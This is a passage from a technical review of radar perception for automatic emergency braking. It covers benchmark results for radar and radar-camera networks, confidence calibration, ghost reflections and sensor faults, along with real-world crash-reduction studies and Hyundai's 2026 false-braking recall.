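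Even the individual rows are less reliable than they look. DinoRADE's score for cars in fog rose from 69.7 to 83.8 when the researchers trained it on all classes and used a newer version of the labels. A change that large suggests that the fog result depends on a few scenes. The 69.7 is therefore weak evidence that the camera did harm in fog, although the same team's radar-only network scored 85.4. The overlap between K-Radar's training and test drives adds to the doubt, since a network can recognise a foggy street it has already seen.

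### Pedestrians and cyclists

K-Radar is one of the few public datasets with full tensors and labelled pedestrians, yet most work on it reports only cars and sometimes lorries. When Leitgeb and colleagues trained RADE-Net on several classes, its AP for cars fell from 64.1 to 56.8, mainly because the network confused cars with buses and trucks. The other classes did much worse:

| Class | RADE-Net (radar) | DinoRADE (radar and camera) |
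|---|---|---|
| Car | 56.8 | 71.4 |
| Bus or truck | 41.0 | 54.9 |
| Pedestrian | 5.4 | 33.0 |
| Bicycle | 1.5 | 21.9 |
| Motorcycle | 0.0 | 3.8 |

The RADE-Net team attributes the network's poor detection of pedestrians and cyclists to their small radar cross-section, interference from the echoes of larger objects, and the small number of examples. Only 1.6% of the labelled training objects in normal weather are pedestrians. But scarcity can't be the whole explanation, because pedestrians make up 28.4% of the training objects in sleet, and RADE-Net's AP for them in sleet was still only 1.4.

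The scoring may account for some of the failure. If the 30% overlap required for cars also applies to pedestrians, a box 60 centimetres wide can be at most 32 centimetres off sideways, with no other error. One azimuth step of the K-Radar sensor is about a degree, or 52 centimetres at 30 metres. A network could therefore find every pedestrian at that distance and still score zero because it placed each one a step to the side. A braking system could use such detections, because a half-metre error rarely changes whether a person appears to be in the car's path.

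*DinoRADE* (2026), by the same researchers, combines RADE-Net's radar processing with DINOv3, an image network pretrained on 1.7 billion images. For each position on the radar's map, the system looks up the matching part of the camera image, and a learned gate sets how much weight the image receives. For cars, the radar-only version scored 61.7, and adding the camera raised this by eight points. The pedestrian score rose far more, from 5.4 to 33.0, but the researchers also changed the training for small objects.

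RADE-Net learns to produce a blob of high probability around the centre of each object. The blob's spread was three azimuth steps, or 2.6 metres at a distance of 50 metres, which is far too wide for a person. DinoRADE reduced it to 0.75 steps, or 65 centimetres. The researchers didn't publish a radar-only score for pedestrians with the narrower blob, so it's unknown how much of the gain came from the camera.

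Even with a camera, an AP of 33 for pedestrians is low, and results varied widely with the weather. DinoRADE reached 51 in fog, where the scenes are simple and pedestrians are common in the training data, but only 1 in normal weather. The network takes 190 milliseconds per frame on a data-centre graphics processor, nearly four times the 50-millisecond cycle of the radar in the braking examples.

### Moving objects with eight antennas

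Fang and colleagues recorded their own dataset, BRIDGE-Liv, to get labels for the velocities of objects as seen from a moving car. The radar has only two transmitters and four receivers, so its angular resolution is about 14 degrees, but it measures velocities up to 23 metres per second. They trained a dozen networks on the same 51,833 frames, split by recording, with the same labels for people, cars, large vehicles and two-wheelers.

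RaMOD takes three successive tensors of range, azimuth and velocity and first estimates the car's own motion. A formula then uses this estimate to predict the velocities that stationary objects must show, and the program blanks out these velocities before the rest of the network detects objects. RaMOD is therefore a hybrid, with a calculated filter between two learned stages. Its AP fell from 80.9 to 74.2 without the training signal for the car's own motion, and to 75.8 with one input tensor instead of three.

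Networks that located objects on a map of range and azimuth did badly with this radar. On that map, FFT-RadNet scored 26.6 and T-FFTRadNet 28.2, against 82.4 for RaMOD and 72.4 for Mamba-RODNet, the best rival that kept velocity as a third dimension. When angles are this coarse, often only velocity separates two objects at the same distance, which is a good reason to keep it. But the networks differ in far more than their treatment of velocity. Fang and colleagues had to adapt several of them to the new task, and FFT-RadNet's first layer was designed for a radar whose transmitters all send at once, unlike theirs. The study also leaves open whether raw samples work better than a spectrum.

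RaMOD's AP of 66.9 for people is not comparable with the far lower results on K-Radar, because RaMOD's boxes mark the area that an object's echo covers in the radar data. A person's echo can spread over 14 degrees, which is more than seven metres at a distance of 30 metres, and a box of that size is much easier to overlap than a person's real outline.

RaMOD's filter removes stationary objects by design, including stopped cars and pedestrians standing in the lane, which most of the American emergency braking tests use. It also removes some moving objects, mainly slower traffic ahead. When the radar's own car drives at 80 km/h, a car ahead driving at 20 km/h approaches at the same speed as a stationary object 41 degrees to the side. If the radar's field of view extends that far, the filter removes both, since it applies the same range of velocities in all directions. Fang and colleagues checked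 which objects were visible after filtering when they made the labels, so such a car may be missing from the test as well.

### How far the comparisons hold up

A fair test of two inputs would use the same network as far as possible, tune both versions equally and train each several times. The T-FFTRadNet pair nearly meets the first condition. In most other comparisons, researchers compare their new network with scores copied from earlier publications. The new network usually scores higher, but the researchers have spent months on it and little or no time on the older ones.

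Scores for the same network also vary between publications. ADCNet has an F1 score of 92 in the paper that introduced it and 89 in *RAVEN*. RADE-Net's AP for cars is 64.1 in its own paper and 66.7 in *DinoRADE*, from the same team. These differences are as large as most of the gaps at the top of the RADIal table. RAVEN's developers describe an 80/20 split between training and validation data but don't say whether they kept each recording within one set, as Yang and colleagues did. If neighbouring frames ended up in both sets, RAVEN's score of 93 is too high.

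A network's score can drop sharply when other researchers adapt it for a comparison. DPFT, which uses radar and camera data, had an AP of 56.1 for cars when its developers trained it on cars alone. Its AP for cars fell to 39.0 when Leitgeb and colleagues retrained it on five classes to compare it with DinoRADE. They acknowledge that DPFT's design suits a single class and that the comparison may be unfair to it.

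K-Radar's labels are biased towards sensors other than radar, because missing labels were filled in automatically from lidar and camera data. Lidar detects less in bad weather, and Leitgeb and colleagues estimate that rain, fog or snow at least partly blocks the camera's view in about 17,000 of the 35,000 frames. Among DinoRADE's supposed false alarms, they found real vehicles without labels, many of them parked or oncoming. Missing labels lower the score of a network that detects unlabelled vehicles, and also train it to ignore real ones.

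For braking, the rate of false alarms matters more than the ranking, and neither benchmark reports it per kilometre or per hour. With a precision of 95%, a recall of 89% and 1.16 labelled vehicles per frame, ADCNet reports roughly one false vehicle every 18 frames, or about one per second at twenty frames per second. Most of these would not lie in the car's path, a tracker would remove many of them, and some may be real vehicles without labels. A stricter confidence threshold would reduce the number further, but the network would miss more vehicles. Even so, a carmaker that aims for less than one false activation in a million kilometres learns little from a test with a few thousand frames. K-Radar has no labels for cans, steel plates or manhole covers, so reporting a steel plate as a car lowers a network's score no more than reporting a car in an empty field.

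## Tests with changed sensors, unfamiliar objects and faults

Most of the scores so far come from test data recorded with the same radar as the training data, often on the same roads. Production cars encounter streets and objects that are missing from the training data, and a parking bump can misalign the radar. Accuracy then drops, and the braking function can only allow for this if the classifier's probabilities drop too.

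### Confidence in a new scene

The Bosch study that found a 22-point drop in accuracy between a familiar and a rearranged scene was mainly about how well confidence matched accuracy. Patel and colleagues measured this with the expected calibration error (ECE). The ECE is calculated by sorting predictions into bins by confidence, then averaging the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighted by the number of predictions in each.

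Suppose a classifier classifies 200 objects. It gives 100 of them a confidence of 95% and gets 80 right, a gap of 0.15. It gives the other 100 a confidence of 60% and gets 55 right, a gap of 0.05. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of the two gaps, 0.10. A perfectly calibrated classifier would score 0.

Patel and colleagues trained ten networks on about 192,000 crops of seven kinds of object from the familiar scene. They also used 2,446 crops from that scene to fit three corrections, which adjust a trained network's probabilities without retraining it. Temperature scaling uses a single learned number, I-Max sorts the outputs into bins and gives each bin a new probability, and the third method fits a Gaussian process, a flexible statistical curve.

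| Correction | Accuracy, familiar scene | ECE, familiar scene | Accuracy, new scene | ECE, new scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7% | 0.117 | 59.4% | 0.307 |
| Temperature scaling | 81.7% | 0.064 | 59.4% | 0.224 |
| I-Max | 81.6% | 0.011 | 59.2% | 0.155 |
| Gaussian process | 81.7% | 0.019 | 59.4% | 0.134 |

The uncorrected networks' accuracy fell by 22 points between the familiar scene and the new one, but their average confidence fell only from roughly 93% to 90%. These averages are estimated by adding the expected calibration error (ECE) to accuracy, which works because the networks were overconfident throughout. Even their wrong answers in the new scene had an average confidence of 85%.

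The corrections removed nearly all of the overconfidence in the familiar scene but only about half of it in the new one. They adjust for the level of overconfidence found on data like the validation data, and overconfidence was much greater in the new scene.

The researchers also added seven kinds of artificial disturbance to the crops, at three strengths. As the strength increased, accuracy fell to 76%, 51% and 37%, while the uncorrected networks stayed about as confident as before. The researchers acknowledge that these disturbances only roughly resemble real ones, but the results show that a network's confidence does not always fall with its accuracy.

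### Label smoothing and the braking threshold

A follow-up changed the training instead. An ordinary training label gives the right class a probability of 100%, even if the object returned one faint peak from 40 metres away. Label smoothing takes a share ε of that probability and spreads it over all classes, usually with the same ε for every example. Patel, Beluch and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Uncertainty of Deep Learning-based Object Classification on Radar Spectra*, let ε grow with the distance R:

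ε = 1 − exp(−α (R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min))

With α set to 0.5, the nearest object keeps its full label, while the farthest object's label is reduced by 39%. A second version uses the average received power of the crop instead of the distance. Both versions were tested in two new scenes with objects up to 43 metres away.

| Training labels | Accuracy, scene 2 | ECE, scene 2 | Accuracy, scene 3 | ECE, scene 3 |
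|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 52.5% | 0.227 | 57.1% | 0.191 |
| Fixed smoothing | 53.1% | 0.108 | 57.4% | 0.102 |
| Smoothing by distance | 53.2% | 0.048 | 57.8% | 0.033 |
| Smoothing by power | 53.5% | 0.036 | 57.4% | 0.033 |

Smoothing the labels by power cut the expected calibration error (ECE) by more than 80% in both scenes and left accuracy almost unchanged. Calibration also stayed about the same at all distances, while the ordinary network's calibration got worse at longer distances, where a braking system has to decide. Using a little radar knowledge in the labels improved calibration more than the generic method did.

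However, distance and power don't indicate whether a scene is new. The published results cover only new scenes, so a network whose confidence is suitably low at 53% accuracy may be underconfident where it is right 80% of the time. Its calibration still worsened as artificial disturbance of the crops increased.

The ECE also covers only the most probable class, so it does not measure the calibration of the small probabilities, which matter most. As calculated earlier, a car may have to brake at a pedestrian probability of about 1%, even if the classifier's first choice is a stop sign.

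Label smoothing distorts small probabilities. If it spreads 39% of the label equally over seven classes at 43 metres, each class gets 5.6%. A network that had learned these labels perfectly would then give every object at that distance at least a 5.6% probability of being a pedestrian, and a car that brakes at that probability would brake for all of them. Even fixed smoothing with ε = 0.1 gives a minimum of 1.4%. Engineers can calculate this minimum and subtract it, but nobody has tested whether the resulting probabilities are well calibrated.

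### From one radar to another

Ulrich and colleagues wrote in 2020 that reflections "generalize well over different versions of a radar sensor", while using spectra would require either an extremely large dataset or new training data for each version. They reported no experiment on this, but the claim is physically reasonable. A reflection's position, speed and RCS are in the same physical units for every radar, while the number of cells an object covers in a spectrum depends on the bandwidth.

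But the number of reflections also changes with the radar. With a coarser sensor or a stricter CFAR threshold, the radar detects fewer reflections from the same car and may miss the outermost ones, from which DeepReflecs can infer an object's width. DeepReflecs' accuracy halved when 5% of one input value was missing, so using reflections as input does not by itself make a classifier robust.

Nobody appears to have published a direct test, which would involve mounting two different radars on one car, training a reflection classifier and a spectrum classifier on the first radar's data, and testing both on the second's. The available experiments each cover part of the question.

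For spectra, the best evidence is from Huang and colleagues, who applied their network to ColoRadar, a public dataset whose modulation and grid size were not in their own recordings. They did not change the network's design. After about 30 minutes of further training on one graphics card, its maps of occupied space had an average error of 0.98 metres, compared with 1.19 and 1.73 metres for two networks trained only on ColoRadar. In one of six locations, the network did worse than the better of these two. Huang and colleagues report results only after the extra training, so they don't show how the network would have done without it.

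*RadarOSV* (2026) reports a similar gain for a network trained first on BRIDGE-Liv, which also contains data from a larger radar than the eight-antenna one described earlier, and then on RaDelft. After one pass through RaDelft, this network had a slightly better overlap score (25.4%) than one trained from scratch for five passes (25.0%). The two datasets use the same radar model with similar settings, though, so the main change is the city.

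Networks trained on spectra can therefore reuse much of what they have learned, and the prediction that each version would need its own full dataset was too pessimistic, at least for changes of modulation. Neither experiment changed the antennas in a controlled way or tested object classification.

The tests with reflections are less encouraging, but they also involve cameras. *CLRNet* (2026) presents a network that works out how a car's sensors are aligned. Its radar-camera version had a median error of 1.8 centimetres when trained and tested on the same dataset, but 139 centimetres when trained on View-of-Delft, which was recorded with a different car and radar. An older method's error rose from 3.8 to 186 centimetres. Alignment depends directly on where the sensors are mounted, so such a change would probably affect a classifier less.

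In *Understanding Cross-Sensor Feature Variations for Generalizable 3D Perception*, Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested the recognition of cars, pedestrians and cyclists across two datasets with different radars. Their detectors combine radar reflections with camera images. To make the detectors transfer better, the researchers varied only the images during training, so the experiment gives little evidence of how much the radar contributes to the problem. The 2020 claim about reflections remains plausible but untested.

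### Objects missing from the training data

The 2021 Bosch study also included five kinds of object that were absent from the networks' training data, including pieces of metal, sandbags and concrete blocks. An ideal classifier would have spread its probability over all seven classes, but the networks assigned these objects to known classes with very high confidence. The Gaussian process reduced this confidence considerably.

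All seven classes in that study were things a car must not hit, so the networks could not label a sandbag as harmless. A production classifier needs a class for harmless objects, and it can then assign an unfamiliar object to either that class or a hazardous one. The car should brake for a concrete block, but braking for a flat piece of metal may be a mistake.

Classifiers that use handcrafted features also have to handle unfamiliar objects. In *Radar-based Road User Classification and Novelty Detection with Recurrent Neural Network Ensembles* (2019), Scheiner, Appenrodt and colleagues computed up to 98 features for each group of reflections and passed them to 21 small networks. Fifteen of the networks each compared two classes, and the other six each decided whether an object belonged to one particular class. If none of those six gave a score of at least 55%, the system labelled the object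 as unknown.

The researchers tested the system on 22 road users of kinds missing from the training data, including motorcyclists, wheelchair users, scooter riders and dogs. It recognised 29% of the samples as unknown, while the average F1 score on the six known classes fell only from 91.5 to 90.8. A version in which all 21 networks voted recognised at most 18%. The 29% is a rough figure because there were so few road users and some were needed to set the threshold.

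Most of the samples the classifier missed were labelled as pedestrians or groups of pedestrians. For braking, that is the better mistake, since a car should stop for a wheelchair user as well. This default is safe for moving road users, but scrap metal on the road doesn't move and has no similarly safe default.

It is also unclear what a braking system should do with an object labelled "unknown", because the system has to either brake or drive on. It can wait for more measurements, though the test with the hidden child leaves little time for that. It can also rely on the camera if the car has one.

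### Ghosts

Walls, parked cars and guard rails reflect radar waves like mirrors. A wave may bounce off a pedestrian, then off a wall, and return to the radar from there. The radar then reports a second pedestrian, called a ghost, where nobody is standing. CFAR detects a strong ghost like any other echo.

Kraus, Scheiner and colleagues (2021), in *The Radar Ghost Dataset*, recorded pedestrians and cyclists moving near surfaces that cause ghost reflections while the test car stood still. They labelled 111 recordings from 21 scenarios by hand, with about 100,000 ghost reflections and 600,000 real ones. They tested on scenarios that were not in the training data.

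Ghosts caused between 36% and 59% of the false alarms in detectors trained without ghost labels. The researchers then labelled ghosts as a separate class and compared two systems. In one, a network learned to group reflections into objects. In the other, a similar network removed the background, and the clustering algorithm DBSCAN then grouped the remaining reflections. The table gives the average precision at 30% overlap.

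| Grouping | Real objects, no ghost labels | Real objects, with ghost labels | Ghosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 87.0 | 80.4 | 57.5 |
| DBSCAN | 86.9 | 78.4 | 55.0 |

Training the networks to recognise ghosts lowered their scores on real people by seven to nine points, probably because they misclassified some real people as ghosts. A braking system that ignored everything labelled as a ghost would miss those people. *Using Machine Learning to Detect Ghost Images in Automotive Radar* (2020), an earlier study by the same team, reports a precision of about 53% for ghosts, so nearly half of what its network labelled as a ghost was something else. The two grouping methods did about equally well here, but DBSCAN was about three points better when the researchers kept pedestrians and cyclists apart and used no ghost labels.

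The networks relied heavily on velocity. Without it, the F1 score for real reflections fell from 95 to about 60, and the networks found almost none of the ghosts whose last bounce was off the wall. The recordings contain hardly any labelled stationary objects, so they can't show how well a network would recognise the ghost of a stopped car.

On a straight road, many of these ghosts would not trigger the brakes. For example, if a wall runs three metres to the left of the radar and a pedestrian stands 20 metres straight ahead, a wave that travels via the wall in both directions produces a ghost six metres to the left, behind the wall. A wave that travels via the wall only on the way out produces a ghost in the pedestrian's direction, 44 centimetres farther away than the pedestrian. Neither adds an obstacle to an empty lane. Bends are harder, as are walls or lorries across the road, because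 the area behind the reflecting surface may then overlap with the car's predicted path.

### A radar with a fault

Researchers rarely study hardware faults because each one has to be produced on a real sensor. For Rad-R, Mallick and colleagues mounted a radar with 192 virtual antennas behind a car's front grille and damaged its signal in four ways, each at a mild and a severe level:

- A motor with an off-centre weight shook the radar at 20 or 40 hertz.
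- A jig turned it sideways by 5 or 10 degrees.
- A plastic sheet covered 30% or 60% of its front.
- Copper tape covered 6 or 10 of its 16 receiving antennas.

The team checked each fault level with a separate instrument, such as a motion sensor for the vibration. Rad-R contains nine five-minute recordings, one healthy and one for each fault at each level. The networks learn to identify the fault. The dataset has no labels for road users, so it can't show how much a fault harms pedestrian detection.

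When the researchers trained on the first 80% of each recording and tested on the rest, the best networks scored above 0.98 in F1, averaged over the classes. Then they trained on one level of each fault and tested on the other, and all the scores collapsed:

| Network | Input | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| RadrNet-DS-CI | Normalised raw samples and spectrum | 0.663 |
| ResNet-18 | Spectrum | 0.628 |
| RadrNet-CI | Normalised raw samples | 0.612 |
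| RadrNet | Raw samples | 0.545 |
| RadrNet-DS | Raw samples and spectrum | 0.485 |

The networks on unmodified raw samples did worst here, although they had been among the best on familiar recordings. Mallick and colleagues explain that absolute phase contains small offsets that stay constant during a recording, so a network can recognise the recording instead of the fault. Their remedy is a calculation that rescales the signal strength in each frame and replaces each phase with its change from one chirp to the next, which cancels constant offsets exactly. Rescaling, the simplest normalisation, produced most of the gain. In separate tests, it raised the score from 0.545 to 0.631 on its own, while the phase changes alone gave 0.399.

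The top two results are closer than the table suggests. The researchers kept whichever training stage scored best on the test data, which inflates every score in the table. In a separate evaluation without this selection, the best network scored 0.601 and ResNet-18 scored 0.591.

The networks may still use clues other than the faults. The researchers say that a radar turned by a few degrees looks almost normal in the averaged spectrum, because averaging discards the differences between antennas. Yet ResNet-18, whose only input is that spectrum, recognised 84% of the misaligned frames, compared with 73% for the best network overall. The two recordings of a misaligned radar may have had something else in common, such as the stretch of road. This can't be ruled out with Rad-R, because the team made all the recordings on one day with one radar. Rad-R also has only one recording of a healthy radar,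 so it can't be used to estimate how often such a monitor would raise a false alarm on another day.

### Failures with and without a warning

Engineers often defend calculated steps by saying that their assumptions are known and can be checked, while a network may fail without any sign. Test results support the point about networks well. The Bosch networks had about 90% confidence in a scene where they were right 59% of the time, and their confidence was just as high for objects that were not in their training data. The networks for Rad-R seemed almost perfect until the test recordings changed.

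A formula's output also doesn't show whether its assumptions have failed. Next to a guard rail, cell-averaging CFAR can let through hundreds of times as many false detections as intended, and its output looks no different. The angle formula gives a ghost as precise a direction as a real person. If the radar is turned by 5 degrees, every calculated position 35 metres ahead is off by three metres, nearly the width of a lane.

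A formula lets an engineer work out in advance what a failure would look like and write a test for it. For example, at 72 km/h, a stationary object 30 degrees to the side approaches at 17.3 metres per second. A radar misaligned by 5 degrees places it at 35 degrees, where a stationary object should approach at 16.4 metres per second. The difference is almost eight velocity cells of the example radar, and the car can repeat the test continually using roadside objects. Covered antennas are even easier to detect because they appear in Rad-R as dips in the power of single channels, but this test has to run before the processor adds the antennas together.

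A physical model can also check a network's output. *Physics-Based Plausibility Assessment of AI-Predicted Vehicle Parameters for Automotive Radar* (Engert, Zaumseil and Brandmeier, 2026) describes such a check for a network that estimates the direction in which a nearby car is pointing. For each estimate, the model calculates where on the car's sides reflections should appear, how many there should be and how strong they should be. The program rotates the estimated outline in one-degree steps, up to 10 degrees either way, and keeps the angle at which the model best matches the measured reflections. In 1,192 test frames, the share of errors of 5 degrees or more fell from 23.7% to 15.9%, and the average error fell from 3.5 to 2.8 degrees.

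The check corrects estimates, but a large correction is still only weak evidence that the network was wrong. When the researchers gave the check the true directions from the frames used to tune the model, it still changed them by an average of 3.35 degrees. They also tested only one car, indoors, at distances up to 25 metres, with a stationary radar to which they had tuned the model. A similar check on an object's class would need a model of how pedestrians, cans and steel plates reflect radar signals, and classification is given to a network mainly because there is no such model.

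## Evidence from production cars and radar hardware

Police records show that cars with automatic emergency braking run into the vehicle ahead about half as often as comparable cars without it. But the records don't include how a car's radar processed its signals, and most studies don't separate cars with radar from cars that rely on a camera. Hardware announcements from autumn 2026 indicate which forms of processing carmakers can build into future models.

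### Counting crashes that did not happen

The largest studies come from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which carmakers and NHTSA pool their data. Its *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) uses equipment data on 98 million cars from model years 2015 to 2023, supplied by nine carmakers with more than 80% of US sales. MITRE, the research organisation that runs the partnership, matched these cars to police reports from 16 states and found that 7.7 million had been in a crash between 2016 and 2023.

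The researchers did not know how far each car had driven, so they could not calculate crashes per kilometre. They used a method called quasi-induced exposure, which compares two groups of cars from rear-end crashes. Emergency braking should make a car less likely to be the one that strikes, but it should hardly affect how often another car strikes it from behind. The struck cars therefore serve as a sample of the cars on the road. If a and b are the numbers of striking cars with and without emergency braking, and c and d the same numbers for struck cars, the estimated reduction is

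E = 1 − (a / b) / (c / d)

Counts in PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026), the partnership's August report on the same pool of cars, give a rough version of this calculation. About 20.8% of the striking cars had emergency braking, compared with 37.9% of the struck cars, which gives a reduction of 57%. The published estimate is lower, at 49.1%, because it corrects for other differences between cars with and without the system. Cars with emergency braking are newer, for example, and newer cars crash less in general. PARTS corrects for model year, driver age, speed limit, weather and a dozen or so other factors, and corrects further for cars from 2020 onwards, since few of those lack the system.

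The table gives the corrected reductions in per cent.

| Rear-end crashes | All model years | 2015–2017 | 2021–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 49.1 | 45.5 | 51.6 |
| With moderate or worse injury | 55.3 | 49.1 | 58.5 |
| With serious or fatal injury | 41.8 | 36.1 | 44.3 |

The figure is higher for injury crashes than for all crashes partly because a car that brakes too late to avoid a collision still hits more slowly, which may prevent injuries. PARTS could not separate crashes that braking prevented from those it made milder. PARTS suggests that serious crashes more often involve high speeds or impaired drivers, which the systems are not designed for.

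The system's effectiveness has improved modestly over time. Relative to cars without the system, the newest group had about 11% fewer rear-end crashes than the oldest. The rise in effectiveness is statistically significant for all crashes, but the report is inconsistent on whether it is significant for crashes with moderate or worse injury. Its summary also gives a rise from 44% to 53%, slightly more than the detailed results show. MITRE's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance*, from January 2025, attributes a similar rise to better technology. Better sensors, better classifiers, stronger braking or a wider range of speeds could each have produced the rise, and the studies have no data to separate their effects.

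Results from single manufacturers are consistent with this. The University of Michigan Transportation Research Institute (UMTRI, 2026) matched about 12 million General Motors (GM) cars from model years 2020 to 2024 to more than 700,000 crashes in 18 states. It estimated that emergency braking reduced rear-end injury crashes by 57%. The institute worked independently on this estimate, but GM supplied the equipment data and its staff have co-written earlier studies in the series.

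Insurance data cover a broader range of incidents. The Highway Loss Data Institute, a sister organisation of IIHS, studied Mazda cars from model years 2015 to 2023 and found 13% fewer property damage claims with emergency braking alone, according to Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026). This is compatible with the police data if about a quarter of such claims come from rear-end crashes that the system could prevent. The study compared six bundles of driver assistance features, and IIHS's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* (2026) reports that updated versions also did better in this study.

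### Pedestrians

Braking for pedestrians, the task that depends most on correct classification, has prevented far fewer crashes. PARTS estimates that it reduced frontal crashes that injured someone outside a vehicle by 8.5% (95% confidence interval 3.6% to 13.2%), and those with serious or fatal injuries by 10.0%. These figures include crashes with cyclists and people on scooters or in wheelchairs, whom a system designed for pedestrians may not recognise.

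UMTRI found a much larger reduction, 35%, for GM's pedestrian braking. An earlier study of GM cars from model years 2013 to 2020 found 23%, but the two figures are not strictly comparable because the later one covers only crashes with at least a possible injury. The gap between GM and the PARTS average could reflect better systems at GM, but also differences in the studies' crash definitions and corrections.

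The August report looked for conditions in which cars with pedestrian braking turn up unusually often in these crashes. Of the cars that hit teenagers aged 15 to 19, 29.3% had the system, compared with about 25% of the cars in all such crashes. PARTS could not explain the difference but suggests that teenagers may behave in ways that leave the sensors less time. Lighting made no statistically significant difference, but the analysis covered only 7,447 crashes, so this is weak evidence against a night-time problem.

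### Snow, bends and darkness

The same report has nearly half a million cases for rear-end crashes, enough to compare driving conditions. The table applies the simple formula above to the report's published shares. The resulting reductions are uncorrected, so they are all somewhat too high, and only the differences between rows are informative.

| Condition | Striking cars with emergency braking | Struck cars with emergency braking | Uncorrected reduction |
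|---|---|---|---|
| Dry road | 20.6% | 38.2% | 58% |
| Wet road | 21.0% | 36.5% | 54% |
| Snow or slush | 27.7% | 33.8% | 25% |
| Ice or frost | 30.5% | 36.0% | 22% |
| Daylight | 20.5% | 38.2% | 58% |
| Dark, no street lighting | 21.0% | 34.1% | 49% |
| Fog or smoke | 19.9% | 33.0% | 50% |
| Straight road | 20.5% | 37.9% | 58% |
| Bend | 25.4% | 37.3% | 43% |

Snow and ice have the largest effect, probably mostly for reasons unrelated to sensors. A car braking from 50 km/h needs about 11 metres to stop at 0.9 g but 49 metres at 0.2 g, a plausible value on snow. On snow, a system that starts braking at a dry-road distance will hit the car ahead however well it classifies objects. PARTS also names sensor limitations and regional differences in equipment as possible causes.

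Bends are more relevant to perception because the object straight ahead is often a sign or a parked car beside the road, while the vehicle that matters is off to one side. The system has to predict the car's path before deciding which echo to brake for. Police reports don't record how tight a bend was, so PARTS could not test whether the benefit shrinks as bends get tighter.

The lower figure for unlit roads is consistent with the cars relying on cameras, since radar works equally well by day and night. But drivers also behave differently at night, and the fleet mixes cars with and without radar. The figure for fog is even less certain, because it comes from 1,138 striking cars and sampling error alone leaves a range from about 40% to 58%.

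### Radar and camera compared

A direct comparison of sensors would be more useful, but PARTS cannot provide one. Its 2025 report states that the data do not distinguish camera-only systems from those that add radar. To protect its members' anonymity, PARTS also publishes no results by brand, so readers cannot infer radar's effect that way.

GM's cars are the best substitute because the company sold both kinds. Leslie, Kiefer and colleagues compared them in *Analysis of the Field Effectiveness of General Motors Model Year 2013-2020* (2022), using 10.9 million cars and crash reports from 14 states, and repeated the comparison for later cars in *Analysis of the Field Effectiveness of General Motors Model Year 2017-2021*. Both studies put cars with radar in a single category called "fusion/radar". The table gives the percentage by which each system reduced rear-end crashes.

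| Cars and crashes | Fusion/radar | Camera | Warning without braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–2020, all crashes | 45 | 40 | 20 |
| 2013–2020, injury crashes | 58 | 55 | 25 |
| 2017–2021, all crashes | 49 | 40 | – |

In the first study, cars with radar had 55 rear-end crashes for every 100 expected without the system, and cars with only a camera had 60, so the radar cars had about 8% fewer. In the second study, radar cars had 15% fewer. The two studies share several model years, so the second is only partly independent confirmation of the first.

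Radar probably explains some of this gap, but the two groups may also have differed in the speeds at which they could brake, how hard they braked and who bought them. The researchers corrected for vehicle type and driver age, among other things, but could not correct for the design of the braking system. GM's newest results don't settle this, because UMTRI's summary gives one figure for all emergency braking.

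A camera may pick up only a pedestrian's legs at night under low beams without street lighting, according to a Driving Vision News (2026) report on an industry workshop. Carmakers then need a second sensor, and at current prices they typically choose radar. NHTSA's night tests are consistent with this, but the argument rests on test-track conditions, and no crash study has yet measured the benefit of adding radar.

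Even a clean comparison between radar and camera would not show how learned processing compares with calculated processing, because carmakers and their suppliers do not publish which steps of the radar chain use a neural network. A radar in the GM data may have had a classifier with handcrafted features, a small neural network applied to reflections, or no object classifier of its own. Researchers therefore cannot attribute any part of the 45% or 49% to a particular pipeline.

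### Does emergency braking cause rear-end crashes?

Crash statistics are a poor source of evidence on false braking. If a car brakes for a drinks can and is not hit, there is no police report. If another car hits it, the report lists a struck car but may omit the emergency braking.

Such crashes would nevertheless make the system look more effective than it is, because they would add cars with emergency braking to the group of struck cars, which PARTS uses as its measure of exposure. If emergency braking made a car 5% more likely to be struck from behind, a true reduction of 46.6% in striking crashes would appear as 49.1%.

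A second method provides a check by using the distance each car drove instead of the struck cars. According to NHTSA's *Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety*, it gives a reduction of 50%, compared with 48% for the usual method. If false braking caused many extra crashes, the mileage estimate would be clearly lower than the usual one, but it is slightly higher. This suggests that false braking doesn't often cause crashes. The comparison can't exclude an increase of a few per cent, since newer cars may be struck less often for unrelated reasons, and it doesn't cover false braking that only frightens people.

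### Hyundai's recall

Hyundai is recalling 421,078 vehicles in the United States because they may brake suddenly and earlier than the driver expects, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V316* (2026), which Hyundai submitted on 18 May. The recall covers the Tucson, its two hybrid versions and the Santa Cruz pickup, all from model years 2025 and 2026. Hyundai had received 376 reports by 27 April. In four of these cases another vehicle hit the Hyundai from behind, and the reports allege four injuries.

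The filing attributes the problem to the front camera's software, which Hyundai describes as "conservatively tuned to detect impending frontal crashes". The software used parameters such as speed, the driver's actions and the distance to surrounding vehicles. Hyundai does not mention a radar fault. Its instructions for dealers, *Front View Camera Forward Collision Avoidance (FCA) Logic Improvement (Recall 302)* (2026), call for new camera software and, if a particular fault code appears, recalibration of the camera, but no repair to the radar.

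The description also suggests that recognition was not the main problem, since the new software changes the timing of the braking and the distance to the vehicle ahead at which it starts. The old version apparently reacted to real vehicles too early, an error in the braking threshold that a better radar classifier would not have corrected. The recall is an example of the early braking that carmakers had warned NHTSA about, although the filing does not link the tuning to the no-contact rule.

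Hyundai decided on the recall 16 months after it began investigating. An owner's complaint prompted the investigation in January 2025, and Hyundai's engineers first reproduced the braking on 19 June, in the company's own cars. They then collected driving data wirelessly from customers' cars. NHTSA asked about the complaints in September. In March 2026 Hyundai proposed a service campaign (a voluntary repair programme), and in May, after NHTSA had responded, it decided on a recall.

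There was about one report for every 1,100 cars. If the cars had driven an average of 10,000 kilometres each, which is a guess, that would be one report per 11 million kilometres. By the rule of three, a carmaker would have to drive about 34 million kilometres without a false activation to rule out a rate that high before selling the car. Most drivers who experience needless braking probably never report it, so the true rate was probably higher and easier to detect. Still, the recall shows that a fault can pass a carmaker's tests and be discovered only by customers. Hyundai estimates that 1% of the recalled cars have the defect.

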